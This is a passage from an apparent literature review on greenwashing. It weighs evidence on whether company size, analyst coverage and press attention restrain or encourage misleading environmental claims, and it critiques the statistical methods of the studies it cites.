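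The regression includes two other rough measures of generic visibility: the number of employees, and whether the company appeared on any of 116 lists of highly regarded companies, such as *Fortune*'s "100 Best Companies to Work For". Neither had a clear effect. But each coefficient estimates the effect of one measure with the others held constant, and famous companies usually score high on all three, so the combined effect could be larger than any single coefficient suggests.

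### Does scrutiny make size matter?

Marquis and Toffel focused more on size in the 2012 version, which covered 4,484 companies in 38 countries, because they were testing their hypothesis that generic visibility restrains companies only under scrutiny. Sales again had no detectable effect on average. The effect was more negative in countries with closer global connections and in countries with stronger civil liberties and political rights. It also seemed more negative in countries with more environmental groups, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

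This is the most direct evidence that visibility restrains greenwashing when someone is checking, but the effect is small. In the most globally connected country in the sample, a roughly sixfold increase in sales was associated with a greenwashing score about 0.024 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A comparable increase in estimated damage lowered the score by 0.11. As before, the damage variable may account for some of the effect of size.

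The treatment of missing data is more worrying. When a country had no value for one of these traits, Marquis and Toffel entered zero and added a variable marking it as missing. This variable corrects the average score of companies in that country, but not the estimate of how the effect of sales varies between countries. According to the later version, Hong Kong and Taiwan had no value on the globalization index, and Hong Kong and South Korea had none for civil liberties and political rights. If the same values were missing in 2012, the regression treated Hong Kong as the least globally connected place in the sample and South Korea, a democracy, as having no civil liberties or political rights. Each pair accounts for about 5% of the companies, which could be enough to create part of the pattern.

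The later version reports that other ways of handling missing data made little difference to most of its results. But it dropped the hypothesis about generic visibility and kept sales only as a control, so those checks don't cover the 2012 finding. The idea that fame restrains companies only under scrutiny is still plausible and fits the models well, but the evidence for it in these data is weaker than it appears from the significance tests.

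### Intentions, programs and pollution

Selective disclosure scores don't capture decoupling. The broadest source on decoupling is Bowen's (2014) meta-analysis, *Symbolic gaps in environmental strategies*. Bowen argues that large companies have more need to look legitimate and more power to decide what counts as a legitimate response. Bowen therefore expects a "symbolic gap", with size more closely related to what companies say about the environment than to what they achieve.

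To test this, Bowen collected 70 correlations between company size and some form of voluntary environmental action. They came from 45 studies with a combined sample of more than 85,000. Bowen and a research assistant sorted the correlations by what the original researchers had measured.

| What researchers measured | Example | Number of correlations | Average sample | Average correlation with size |
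|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Having an environmental policy | 16 | 708 | 0.13 |
| Implementation | Starting a recycling scheme | 28 | 187 | 0.10 |
| Impact | Reducing emissions or waste | 26 | 2,700 | −0.01 |

Larger companies were more likely to state green intentions and start green programs, but no more likely to reduce their environmental damage. The difference between intent and impact was statistically significant, but the difference between intent and implementation was not. Bowen takes this as a sign that implementation can be symbolic too. For example, a company can win certification for its environmental management without polluting any less.

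Researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, which often skews meta-analyses. This is probably less of a problem here because most of the original studies included size only as a control variable, so the researchers had little reason to care about the result for size. Bowen also asked other scholars for unpublished work.

The gap is small, though. A correlation of 0.13 means size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in stated intent. Individual correlations also varied widely around the averages, from −0.22 to 0.46, and Bowen calculates that for all three kinds of measure the true relationship could be negative in some settings and strongly positive in others.

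A bigger limitation of the design is that the correlations for intent and for impact come mostly from different studies of different companies. Many of the impact studies used the US Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of chemical releases, while other studies relied on questionnaires or third-party rankings. So the meta-analysis doesn't show that the large companies with the greenest policies were the ones that failed to cut pollution. It also doesn't show that anyone was misled, since a company may adopt a policy and honestly report that its emissions haven't fallen.

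Bowen expected the gap between intent and impact to be widest where monitoring was weak, and tested this with four comparisons, assuming that monitoring was weaker in developing countries than in developed ones, in subsidiaries and plants than in whole companies, in cleaner industries than in dirtier ones, and before 2000 than after 2002. The gap was clearly wider for subsidiaries and plants, but industry and period made no detectable difference. The industry result is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavy polluters behave better because people watch them. The subsidiary result is hard to apply to famous companies, because size in a study of plants usually means the size of the plant, and a huge plant can belong to a company that few people have heard of.

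These findings fit Bowen's account of power and Wickert and colleagues' cost explanation equally well, and the cost explanation doesn't require large companies to have power over anyone. A correlation between size and stated intent is not enough to decide between the two.

The meta-analysis is compatible with the finding that larger companies don't disclose more selectively than smaller ones, because a company can publish its worst emissions figures and still do little to reduce them.

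### Scores that subtract performance from disclosure

Gap measures compare what a company says with what it does, usually by subtracting its performance rating from its disclosure score once both are on a common scale.

Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, measured greenwashing at 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories. They compared Bloomberg's score for the quantity of ESG data a company publishes with a performance score from Asset4, another data provider. A company counts as a greenwasher if it ranks much higher among its peers on disclosure than on performance. The gap between the two rankings was smaller for companies with more independent directors, more institutional investors or shares listed in more than one country, and for companies in less corrupt countries. Yu and colleagues interpret all four as forms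 of scrutiny.

Erol and Çankaya (2023), in *The impacts of firm-level and country-level variables*, applied a similar method to data from 2009 to 2020 on companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller listed companies. They expected larger companies to have smaller gaps on the environmental, social and governance dimensions. But they single out two other factors as reducing the gap on all three: a committee responsible for social responsibility and executive pay tied to sustainability.

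Scores of this kind compare companies with others in the same sample. If every company exaggerated its record to the same degree, none would stand out, and the average gap would still be close to zero. A sample made up entirely of large companies can therefore show whether the largest differ from the rest, but not whether large companies as a group exaggerate more than small ones.

Ruiz-Blanco, Romero and Fernandez-Feijoo (2021), in *Green, blue or black, but washing*, report a clear effect of size. They studied the 100 largest listed companies in the United States from 2013 to 2016, a total of 360 annual observations. They measured a company's "discourse" by searching its reports for sentences on environmental and social topics. Sentences with a monetary value counted three times as much as those with only text, and sentences with other kinds of numbers counted twice as much. They then subtracted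 Bloomberg's ESG rating, their measure of what the company actually did.

Larger companies had smaller gaps, with industry and reporting practices held constant. The coefficient on the logarithm of total assets was −0.015 for environmental and social topics combined (p = 0.004) and −0.019 for environmental topics alone. A company with ten times the assets would have a combined gap about 0.035 smaller, which is a quarter of a standard deviation.

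In the same regression, companies in industries that deal closely with consumers or are well known to the public, such as retailing, banking and telecommunications, had a combined gap 0.035 larger than other companies, the opposite of what Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues had expected. Companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and chemicals, had a gap 0.081 smaller. Taken at face value, being in a visible industry widens the gap as much as a tenfold increase in assets narrows it, and being in an environmentally sensitive industry narrows it more than twice as much. This is roughly what one would expect if domain-specific visibility restrains greenwashing and generic visibility doesn't.

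There are several reasons to doubt the study's apparent effect of size. The sample has no small or medium-sized companies. Assets appear to range from about $11 billion to $2.6 trillion, so the study compares only very large companies. Total assets also exaggerate the size of banks, which hold very large assets relative to their sales or number of employees. Part of the apparent effect could therefore be a difference between banks and other companies.

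The p-values are probably too small as well. Most companies appear in the data four times, and neither their industry nor their relative size changes much from one year to the next, but the regression treats each year's observation as separate evidence. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues say that dependence between years doesn't affect their data. If it did, the true standard errors could be up to twice as large, and the effect of size would then no longer be statistically significant.

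Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reached the opposite conclusion from theirs. In a 2015 study, Roulet and Touboul found that larger companies were more prone to greenwashing. In a 2016 study, Aragón-Correa and colleagues found that the 100 top international companies disclosed more and performed worse than other companies in the same industries.

### Why the sign is so unstable

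Conflicting results are less surprising once one works out what a size coefficient means when the outcome is a gap. Suppose a researcher runs three regressions on the same companies with the same explanatory variables. The outcome is the disclosure score in one, the performance rating in another, and the gap between them in the last. The coefficients on size must then satisfy

size coefficient for the gap = size coefficient for disclosure − size coefficient for performance.

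In ordinary linear regression, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the companies' outcomes, and the weights depend only on the explanatory variables. If a researcher subtracts one outcome from the other and regresses the difference on the same explanatory variables, each coefficient therefore exactly equals the difference between the coefficients from the two separate regressions.

Large companies tend to publish more, and rating agencies tend to mark them higher. The coefficient for the gap between disclosure and performance is therefore a small difference between two larger numbers, and a modest change in either can reverse its sign. Suppose that a one-unit increase in log sales raises the disclosure score by 0.5 and the performance rating by 0.4. The coefficient for the gap is +0.1, and the researcher concludes that large companies greenwash more. If the researcher keeps the same companies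 and reports but uses another agency's rating, which rises by 0.6, the coefficient is −0.1, and the conclusion is that large companies greenwash less.

Marquis and Toffel provide a real example, because they measure selective disclosure as the share of indicators a company publishes minus the share of its damage that those indicators cover. In the 2012 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in log sales raised the first share by 0.020 and the second by 0.030. The difference, −0.010, is the coefficient on sales in their main regression. Larger companies disclosed more on both measures, so the sign of the coefficient depends entirely on which increase was bigger.

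Even that result depends on measuring selectivity by subtracting one share from the other. Relative to the averages of 4.7% and 15.3%, the share of indicators rose by 43% and the share of damage by only 20%, so dividing one share by the other might have shown larger companies to be more selective. Subtraction is a reasonable choice, but the concept of greenwashing doesn't require it.

Random error in the ratings creates a further bias. Researchers usually put the two scores on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. If size is standardized too and the regression has no other variables, each size coefficient is a correlation. Suppose that disclosure and true performance both have a correlation of 0.5 with size, so the true gap between them is uncorrelated with size. If half of the variation in the performance rating is random error, its correlation with size falls to about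 0.35. The size coefficient for the measured gap is then 0.5 minus 0.35, or +0.15, and large companies look like greenwashers only because the rating contains random error.

### Ratings that favor large companies

Ratings can also be systematically wrong. *Mitigating climate change through green investments* (2025), a policy brief from the Kleinman Center, an energy research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that a company's size strongly predicts a high environmental score, whether or not the company is green in terms of its emissions. This holds for size measured by capital, market value or revenue.

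The agencies' methods help to explain this. According to Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues, Bloomberg bases its rating on the information a company discloses, adjusts it using other sources, and lowers it for missing information. Erol and Çankaya used ratings from Refinitiv, which took over the Asset4 scores. These ratings rely on public sources such as company websites and annual reports, and they rank companies on environmental and social matters against others in the same sector. Ranking within sectors adjusts for differences between industries but not for differences in size within an industry. A large company with a department that writes sustainability reports can provide more of the information the ratings use than a small competitor that pollutes just as much per dollar of sales.

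If a performance rating rewards disclosure, subtracting it from a disclosure score no longer isolates the gap between what a company says and what it does, because the rating partly measures what the company says. This hides greenwashing by large companies. Suppose size raises disclosure by 0.5 and true performance by only 0.1. The true coefficient for size on the gap is then +0.4, which means that large companies exaggerate considerably more. If the rating agency's preference for large companies adds another 0.5 to the coefficient for performance, that coefficient becomes 0.6 and the one for the gap becomes −0.1, so large companies appear to exaggerate less than small ones.

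This casts serious doubt on the negative size coefficient among the 100 largest American companies, and it may also explain some of that study's other results. Gaps were smaller for companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of sustainability reporting guidelines, and for companies that had an outside party check their reports. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to more honest reporting. But companies that follow detailed guidelines presumably leave fewer blanks for Bloomberg to penalize, which would raise their ratings even if their conduct were no better.

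Random error in the ratings makes large companies look worse, while favoritism toward them has the opposite effect. Unless researchers know how strong each bias is, they can infer little about whether large companies greenwash more from a positive or negative size coefficient for the gap between disclosure and performance. Publishing separate coefficients for disclosure and performance would help readers see what went into the gap.

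Replacing the rating with something that companies don't report about themselves, such as emissions measured by someone else, would help more. Even emissions data usually fall short of this standard, because companies often supply the figures. Trucost's estimates avoid this problem only by assuming that a company pollutes as much per dollar as its industry does. Still, Bowen's studies of impact come closer to the standard than ESG ratings do. Subtracting their average correlation with size (−0.01) from the one for stated intent (0.13) gives a gap of +0.14, which has the opposite sign from the result for the 100 largest American companies. This gap is only suggestive, because the two correlations come from different sets of companies, but it isn't affected by the rating agencies' apparent preference for large companies.

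## Studies of media and analyst coverage

Counts of analysts or news articles measure visibility more directly than company size does. But attention goes mostly to large companies. *The Allocation of Corporate News* (Guo, Macaulay and Song, 2023) documents that corporate news in the United States is highly concentrated among larger firms. Studies of coverage therefore need to compare companies of similar size.

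Even studies that control for firm size have conflicting results. Two of them reach opposite conclusions about analyst coverage, although they use the same formula for greenwashing and cover almost the same years of the same stock market.

### Monitors or a source of pressure

Analysts at brokerages forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy their shares. According to the monitoring account, they also discourage managers from misleading investors. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Can Analyst Coverage Reduce Corporate ESG Greenwashing?*, point out that analysts visit sites and question managers, which helps them notice when a company's conduct doesn't match its reports. If they publicize a mismatch, journalists, regulators and large investors may take an interest. Analyst coverage would then raise detection risk, the p in B > p × L. Gao and Chen (2024), in *Watchdogs or Enablers?*,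 cite some support from research on financial reporting, which found that companies followed by more analysts manipulate their earnings less.

According to the pressure account, analysts make greenwashing worse by setting short-term targets. Missing an earnings forecast can lower a company's share price and hurt its managers' reputations. Cutting spending on pollution control raises this year's profit, while the damage may take longer to show. Zhang and Wu cite American research in which companies that cut environmental spending to meet earnings targets released more pollution. A sustainability report costs little, so the company keeps publishing one. The gap between what the company says and what it does then widens, even if managers make no new claims. Analysts may also stay quiet about bad news so that managers will keep talking to them.

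The same analyst can add to the pressure on a firm to greenwash and to the risk that it is caught. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether analysts understand environmental claims well enough to challenge them. Gao and Chen doubt that Chinese analysts do, because the analysts' expertise is in finance and China has lacked uniform disclosure standards and mandatory outside checks on ESG reports. Under those conditions, more coverage would increase the pressure without making detection much more likely.

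### Two Chinese studies with opposite results

Both studies measure greenwashing as Bloomberg's disclosure score minus a performance rating from Huazheng, a Chinese rating agency. Both exclude financial companies and companies that the stock exchanges have marked as troubled.

| | Gao and Chen | Zhang and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 8,498 annual observations of 1,282 companies, 2012–2022 | 10,246 annual observations of 1,395 companies, 2011–2021 |
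| Average greenwashing score | −0.46 | −0.02 |
| Is company size held fixed? | Yes, by log of total assets | Yes, by log of total assets |
| Controls that only this study uses | Cash, board size | State ownership, company age, Big Four auditor, whether one person is both chair and chief executive |
| Fixed effects | Industry and year | Industry and year |
| Coefficient on analyst coverage | +0.045 (log) | −0.004 per analyst; −0.055 (log) |
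| Coefficient with index membership as instrument | +0.129 (log) | −0.053 per analyst |
| Coefficient on log of total assets | +0.101 | +0.116 |
| Coefficient on leverage (debts as a share of assets) | −0.54 | +0.45 |

The fixed effects remove average differences between industries and between years. Neither study has fixed effects for companies, so both mostly compare different companies rather than following the same company as its coverage changes.

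The two studies estimate small effects of analyst coverage in opposite directions. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage raises the greenwashing score by 4.5% of a standard deviation in Gao and Chen's data and lowers it by 4.3% in Zhang and Wu's. Both studies find that, with coverage held fixed, a company with ten times the assets has a score about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size among the 100 largest American companies, although all three estimates share the weaknesses of gap measures.

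Gao and Chen also divided their sample to test the pressure explanation. The coefficient on coverage was 0.062 among companies with a low return on assets and 0.029, not statistically significant, among the more profitable ones. It was 0.050 among companies not followed by a star analyst (one on an annual Chinese list of the best analysts) and −0.014 among those that were. Both patterns make sense, since struggling companies feel more pressure and better analysts are harder to fool. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Judging by the reported standard errors, chance could easily explain the difference by profitability, and the difference by star analysts is borderline.

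Zhang and Wu found that analysts reduced greenwashing most in polluting or highly competitive industries and at companies short of finance. The effect was weaker at companies with above-median press coverage (−0.003 per analyst, compared with −0.007 at other companies). This would be expected if detection risk has a ceiling, so that an additional analyst adds little when reporters already follow the company closely.

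### What could have reversed the sign

Several obvious explanations for the studies' differing results fail. Both studies control for firm size in the same way. Zhang and Wu get a negative coefficient whether or not they take the logarithm of analyst coverage, and also when they drop companies that no analyst follows. Each sample covers eleven years, ten of which overlap. The companies are also similar, with nearly the same average assets and leverage and a median of about seven analysts in both samples.

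Zhang and Wu's extra controls are a more promising explanation for the 0.10 difference between the two log coefficients, but they don't seem to account for much of it. Companies audited by one of the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms, score 0.67 higher on greenwashing. If these companies also attract more analysts, leaving out auditors would make the coefficient on analyst coverage too high. To explain the whole difference, a one-unit increase in log coverage would have to raise the probability of having a Big Four auditor by about 15 percentage points among otherwise similar companies, which is a lot when only 12% of companies have one. And when Zhang and Wu predicted the number of analysts from their other variables, having a Big Four auditor made no detectable difference. State ownership and age don't explain much either. State-owned companies have fewer analysts and lower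 greenwashing scores, while older companies have fewer analysts and higher scores, so omitting both would create errors in opposite directions.

Statistical noise may account for part of the disagreement. Gao and Chen have more than six observations per company on average but, unlike Zhang and Wu, don't mention adjusting their standard errors for this. In the worst case, the correct standard errors would be about 2.6 times as large, and Gao and Chen's main result would no longer be significant. That would remove one side of the contradiction but wouldn't explain why Zhang and Wu's estimate is significantly negative.

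The greenwashing scores are the most likely source of the problem. If researchers standardize both scores with the averages and standard deviations of the observations they analyze, the average gap must be zero. Zhang and Wu's average gap is very close to zero, but Gao and Chen's is −0.46. Gao and Chen presumably calculated at least one average from a different group of companies, such as every company that Huazheng rates.

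Scaling scores against a different group shifts their average, which is harmless, but it usually also changes their standard deviation, which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a one-unit increase in log coverage raises the disclosure score by 0.30 and the performance rating by 0.355. The coefficient for the gap between them is −0.055, the same as Zhang and Wu's. If the performance rating has a standard deviation 40% larger in the group used for scaling, its coefficient shrinks to about 0.25 and the gap's coefficient becomes roughly +0.05, close to Gao and Chen's.

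Even this can't be the full explanation, because the coefficient on leverage also reverses, from +0.45 to −0.54, both highly significant. Rescaling could produce a change this large only if debt had implausibly strong effects on both disclosure and performance. The scores or the samples probably differ in some other way, but the two papers don't give enough detail to identify it. Neither paper reports separate regressions for disclosure and performance, which would also help to test the pressure account's prediction that companies with more analysts will perform worse, not just disclose more.

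### Instruments that repeat the disagreement

Analysts choose which companies to follow, so a correlation between analyst coverage and greenwashing may reflect their choices rather than their influence. Both studies try to address this with an instrument, a variable that affects analyst coverage but has no other connection to greenwashing. They use membership of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Gao and Chen record whether a company is in the index each year, while Zhang and Wu record whether it joined during their sample period.

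With a single instrument, the estimated effect of coverage equals the instrument's association with greenwashing divided by its association with coverage. Multiplying the estimated effect by the instrument's association with coverage therefore gives the association between the index and greenwashing, with the control variables held fixed. In Gao and Chen's data, index members have a greenwashing score about 0.08 higher (0.587 × 0.129). In Zhang and Wu's, companies that joined the index have a score about 0.13 lower (2.36 × −0.053). The instruments don't resolve the conflict between the studies, because the association between the index and greenwashing has opposite signs in the two datasets.

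Index membership is also a poor instrument for analyst coverage, because it brings prestige, index-fund investors and public attention as well as analysts. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) found that membership of a flagship index was the strongest predictor of a wide gap between environmental disclosure and emissions performance, with a coefficient of +0.78. They interpret this as ceremonial conformity, much like what Meyer and Rowan described. If membership itself pushes companies to look green, it can't isolate the effect of analysts.

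Zhang and Wu also have a better instrument. They take the brokers that covered each company in 2011 and predict its later coverage from the growth in those brokers' staff, which shouldn't depend on any one company's environmental claims. This method gives a coefficient of −0.012 per analyst, which is only just significant. The coefficient is also negative when they replace the Huazheng ratings with ratings from another provider, Wind. These checks make their result somewhat more credible than Gao and Chen's, but the unexplained reversal for leverage is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

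### European companies and a different measure

European evidence that doesn't depend on ESG ratings also favors the monitoring account. Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025), in *What you see is not what you get*, studied companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index from 2015 to 2023. They scored each company's apparent environmental performance on factors such as emissions targets, efficiency policies and partnerships with environmental organizations. A separate score for real performance combined greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue with counts of reported incidents, such as damage to ecosystems. They chose the weights by fitting a model to hand-collected greenwashing cases.

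Companies covered by more analysts had a smaller gap between apparent and real performance the following year, with sales, industry and year held fixed. The coefficient on log coverage was −0.164 (t = −2.0), so doubling the number of analysts corresponds to a gap about 0.11 smaller, where the apparent and real performance scores each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Group of companies | Coefficient on log coverage | t-value |
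|---|---|---|
| Smaller half by sales | −0.137 | −1.9 |
| Larger half by sales | −0.061 | −0.4 |
| Higher half by carbon intensity | −0.432 | −3.5 |
| Lower half by carbon intensity | −0.008 | −0.1 |
| Energy, industrials, utilities and basic materials | −0.284 | −2.0 |
| Other industries | −0.104 | −1.1 |

Kathan and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest in small companies, carbon-intensive companies and "brown" industries. The result for carbon intensity is convincing, because the difference between the more and less carbon-intensive halves is statistically significant. The result for size is not convincing, because the estimate for larger companies is so imprecise that the true effect could be as strong as for smaller ones. Even the smaller companies in the index are among Europe's 600 most valuable.

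The carbon result suggests that analysts matter where environmental claims affect a company's value. A steelmaker's emissions affect its future costs in a way that a software company's usually don't, so analysts have a financial reason to check them. Heavy emitters also have domain-specific visibility, and Marquis and Toffel expected scrutiny to work best in such cases.

If companies that analysts follow closely also get more press, more of their incidents will come to light, which lowers their measured real performance and widens the gap. The true restraining effect of analyst coverage might therefore be larger than the estimate. However, the regressions compare different companies and don't use an instrumental variable, so analysts may just prefer to follow companies that exaggerate less.

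Kathan and colleagues also tested the type of gap measure that both Chinese studies use. They subtracted ratings by LSEG, a financial data company, from Bloomberg's disclosure scores and sorted the observations into four equal groups by the size of the gap. The group with the widest gaps contained 98 of the 391 known greenwashing cases, or 25%, which is what random sorting would produce. When they used Bloomberg's own performance ratings instead of LSEG's, that group contained 119 of 376, or 32%. Known cases are an imperfect test, but the gap measure may have little to do with deception, even though the Chinese studies disagree about what causes it.

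### Bad press and cleaner-looking factories

Press attention is more varied, since an article may praise a company, criticize it or just report its earnings. *Window Dressing in Impression Management* (2024) counts negative articles about 274 listed Chinese manufacturers in roughly 600 newspapers from 2000 to 2010. It uses environment ministry data on how many wastewater treatment facilities each manufacturer had and how much wastewater it discharged.

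Companies with more negative coverage had more treatment facilities (a coefficient of 0.118) but also discharged more wastewater (0.380). Since both discharge and coverage are in logarithms, twice as many critical articles was associated with about 30% more wastewater. (The abstract describes emissions as falling, but the results and discussion show that they rose.) The proposed explanation is that companies under attack buy equipment because outsiders can see it, but then leave it idle, or expand production to recover the cost, because outsiders can't easily monitor the discharge. The pattern remained when the count excluded environmental stories, so companies might be using green investment to distract from unrelated scandals.

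This would be a costly form of greenwashing, similar to the visible spending in Wu, Zhang and Xie's model, and gap measures could miss it for the same reason.

Company size could also explain the data. A large manufacturer has more treatment facilities, more wastewater and more reporters writing about it, and the main regressions don't hold size fixed. The results reportedly stay consistent in a robustness check that adds the company's total output, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the study has no data on whether companies used their equipment, so the idling is an inference. It also doesn't follow companies through a scandal to see whether they bought the equipment afterward.

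### Volume, tone and subject

Studies that only count articles have found little sign that the press restrains greenwashing. In Zhang and Wu's regressions, above-median press coverage had no detectable effect on greenwashing at companies that no analysts followed. For a company with the average number of analysts, the coefficients imply a negligible increase of about 0.02 in the greenwashing score. A study of executive pay at Chinese companies, *The effect of CEO’s compensation in driving corporate ESG greenwashing*, reports a clearer positive association between media attention and greenwashing, with coefficients of 0.069 and 0.085.

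The same pay study found that companies with Big Four auditors had greenwashing scores 0.53 to 0.64 higher, close to Zhang and Wu's figure of 0.67. Companies that hire these auditors probably publish more information of every kind, which raises their disclosure scores. This is more likely than the most prestigious auditors encouraging deception. The positive coefficients on media attention could have the same cause, because companies that publish a lot also give journalists more to write about.

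Counting articles also treats praise and criticism as equivalent. To measure tone, *Unveiling the “Veil” of information disclosure* uses the Janis–Fadner coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when coverage is more favorable. If a company has e positive articles and c negative ones, and e is larger, the coefficient is

(e² − ec) / (e + c)².

The coefficient is 0.375 for a company with 30 positive articles and 10 negative ones, and also for a company with ten times as much coverage, 300 positive and 100 negative. A study therefore can't test whether fame matters using only this coefficient, or whether criticism matters using only a count of articles.

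*Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of computer methods for analyzing text, describes research in which companies with more negative news coverage also had more cheap talk, or empty statements, in their climate disclosures. Favorable coverage can accompany real effort. *Positive Press, Greener Progress* links positive ESG news about Chinese companies to more patents in energy technology, partly because good publicity made it easier to raise money. Neither result shows whether the coverage came first, since journalists may criticize companies for empty talk and praise them for inventions.

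Gies College of Business (2026) describes research on how media attention to climate change affects companies financially. The attention did more harm to high-profile companies, such as members of the S&P 500, and to companies whose climate coverage had been more favorable than their performance justified. This is some evidence that L, the cost of exposure, rises with visibility. But the study's measure of greenwashing depends on favorable press, so a company with no press coverage could hardly score highly on it.

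Investigation differs from general criticism because someone has to check a particular claim. Campaign groups often check claims in advertisements, labels and packaging. According to *The Value of NGO Activism* (2025), their allegations led to more negative coverage and lower share prices, and companies accused over climate claims later reduced their emission intensity. Counting articles would give such an investigation the same weight as a story about a new chief executive.

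The subject of the attention may matter as much as its tone. *Retail investor attention* found that companies that attracted more interest from small investors increased their ESG disclosure more than their real engagement, which widened the gap between the two. By contrast, Fu, Rasiah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of public environmental concern on corporate greenwashing*, found that public concern about the environment substantially reduced greenwashing among Chinese listed companies between 2012 and 2022. Small investors mostly want to know whether a share will rise, so their interest is closer to generic visibility, while environmental concern is closer to domain-specific visibility. These findings fit Marquis and Toffel's distinction well, although the two studies differ in more than the type of attention.

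### Green claims attract coverage

Companies make green claims partly to get coverage, but all these regressions treat coverage as the cause and greenwashing as the effect. In *Media Coverage of Firms in the Presence of Multiple Signals*, Bettinazzi, Jacqueminet and colleagues (2024) looked for combinations of environmental signals that went with favorable coverage in 118 cases from the energy utility industry. Some signals showed that a utility followed accepted norms, such as donations, association memberships and certifications. Others set it apart, such as changes to its products or processes, partnerships with other companies, and good environmental ratings.

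Costa's *When the Media Believe That a Firm is Really Green* uses more than 11,000 articles from 2008 to 2013 to identify which combinations of signals won utilities favorable coverage. Certifications and ratings carried the most weight because they came from third parties, but they didn't guarantee good press. Utilities did well if they built a consistent message around one highly credible signal, or paired a credible signal of one type with weaker signals of the other. A mixture of weak signals could win favorable coverage only for a while.

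Greenwashing can itself generate coverage, which can create a correlation between the two even where coverage has no effect on greenwashing. Suppose two otherwise identical companies each get 20 articles in a normal year, and one launches a misleading green campaign that generates 10 flattering stories. A researcher will see that the company with 30 articles greenwashes more than the one with 20, and may conclude that press attention encourages greenwashing. Similarly, if journalists expose the campaign, their articles add to the count of negative stories about a company that was already greenwashing, even if fear of such articles deters many others.

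Reverse causation can make estimates of the effect of media coverage too high or too low. *The impact of environmental information disclosure on enterprises' green preference* found that Chinese companies with better environmental disclosure received slightly less media attention, perhaps because they left reporters less to uncover. A researcher can't tell which way an estimate is biased without knowing how the companies and journalists in the sample interact.

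Analyst coverage has the same problem, and the two types of coverage also affect each other. *Analyst Site Visits and Corporate Environmental Information Disclosure* notes that journalists draw on analysts' work and analysts follow the news. In *Analyst coverage and manufacturing enterprise green transition*, Chinese manufacturers covered by more analysts also faced more legitimacy pressure, as measured by media coverage. If a regression includes only one type of coverage, the estimated effect of that type will therefore include some of the effect of the other.

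Green claims can themselves attract coverage, so studies often use the previous year's coverage, which this year's claims can't have caused. When Gao and Chen did this, their coefficient on coverage fell from 0.045 to 0.030 but remained significant. This only partly solves the problem, because a green campaign can last for years and attract attention throughout. A more convincing test would use a change in coverage unrelated to the companies' own claims, such as one caused by a merger between two brokers or the closure of a local newspaper.

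## Natural experiments in which scrutiny was lost

When two brokers merge, both may have an analyst following the same company, and the merged firm often dismisses one of them. The company then loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its environmental conduct or claims. The same usually holds when a broker shuts down because of competition or new regulation, and it may hold when a local newspaper closes. These natural experiments reduce scrutiny of some companies but not others, so researchers can compare how the two groups behave afterward.

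Correlational studies are prone to reverse causation because a company can attract reporters by launching a green campaign. Comparisons based on broker mergers largely avoid this problem because a company can't cause brokers to merge.

### How the comparison works

In a hypothetical study, researchers score companies' greenwashing from 0 to 100 before and after some of them lose their local newspaper. They then compare the change in scores at those companies with the change at the others, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

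| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose local newspaper closed | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Similar companies elsewhere | 35 | 41 | +6 |
| Difference | 5 | 11 | +6 |

The newspaper closure raised scores by an estimated 6 points. Scores rose by 12 points at the affected companies and by 6 where no newspaper closed, and subtracting this general rise gives the estimate. Comparing the groups only after the closure would overstate the effect at 11 points, because that figure includes the 5 points by which the affected companies already scored higher.

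The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure. If the affected companies would have had a 10-point rise anyway, the true effect is 2. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but some other shock could still have occurred at the same time as the closure.

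Comparing each company with its own past also removes any constant bias in its score. For example, rating agencies seem to favor large companies, but if that favoritism stays the same from year to year, it doesn't affect the change in score. The comparison doesn't remove a bias that the event itself creates. If a rating agency relies on news reports, it will probably record fewer scandals after a newspaper closes, and the company's performance rating may rise even though its conduct hasn't improved.

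### Companies that lost an analyst

Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2024), in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic emissions at American companies around 35 broker closures and mergers between 1999 and 2011. They found 303 cases, across 254 companies, in which a company lost analyst coverage this way, and matched each to an unaffected company in the same industry with similar size, profitability and assets. They then compared emissions in the last financial year before the event with those in the first full year after it.

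The affected companies lost about one analyst relative to the others, and their emissions rose by about 43% relative to the others' (0.361 in log terms). Emissions per dollar of sales rose by a similar amount, so the companies weren't simply producing more. They also received 7.3% more enforcement actions from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

A 43% increase in emissions is a lot to attribute to the loss of one analyst, though it amounts to only 13% of a standard deviation because emissions vary so much between companies. The increase also came mainly from companies that had polluted relatively little, so it may represent few additional pounds. The matched sample contains only 116 comparison companies, each matched to 2.6 cases on average, so a few unusual companies could have affected the result. But Jing and colleagues got similar results without matching, and the difference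 in emissions between the two groups had been stable over the preceding three years.

Emissions rose more at companies that few analysts had followed before the loss. In the third of affected companies with the least coverage, the average company had 4.5 analysts, so losing one removed about 22% of its coverage. In the third with the most, the average was 17.4, so losing one removed about 6%. Emissions clearly rose in the first group, but the evidence for a rise in the second was weak. This is what one would expect if detection risk has a ceiling. Emissions also rose more at companies with weak shareholder rights and at those whose plants were far from the EPA office supervising them, where there was less other monitoring for an analyst to duplicate.

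Jing and colleagues examined how analysts could have this effect. Three-quarters of the departed analysts had taken part in the company's earnings calls during the previous year. Only 134 of 1,995 call transcripts included questions about the environment, and these questions became rarer at companies that lost an analyst. Those companies also spent less on environmental protection and were less likely to tie executives' pay to environmental goals.

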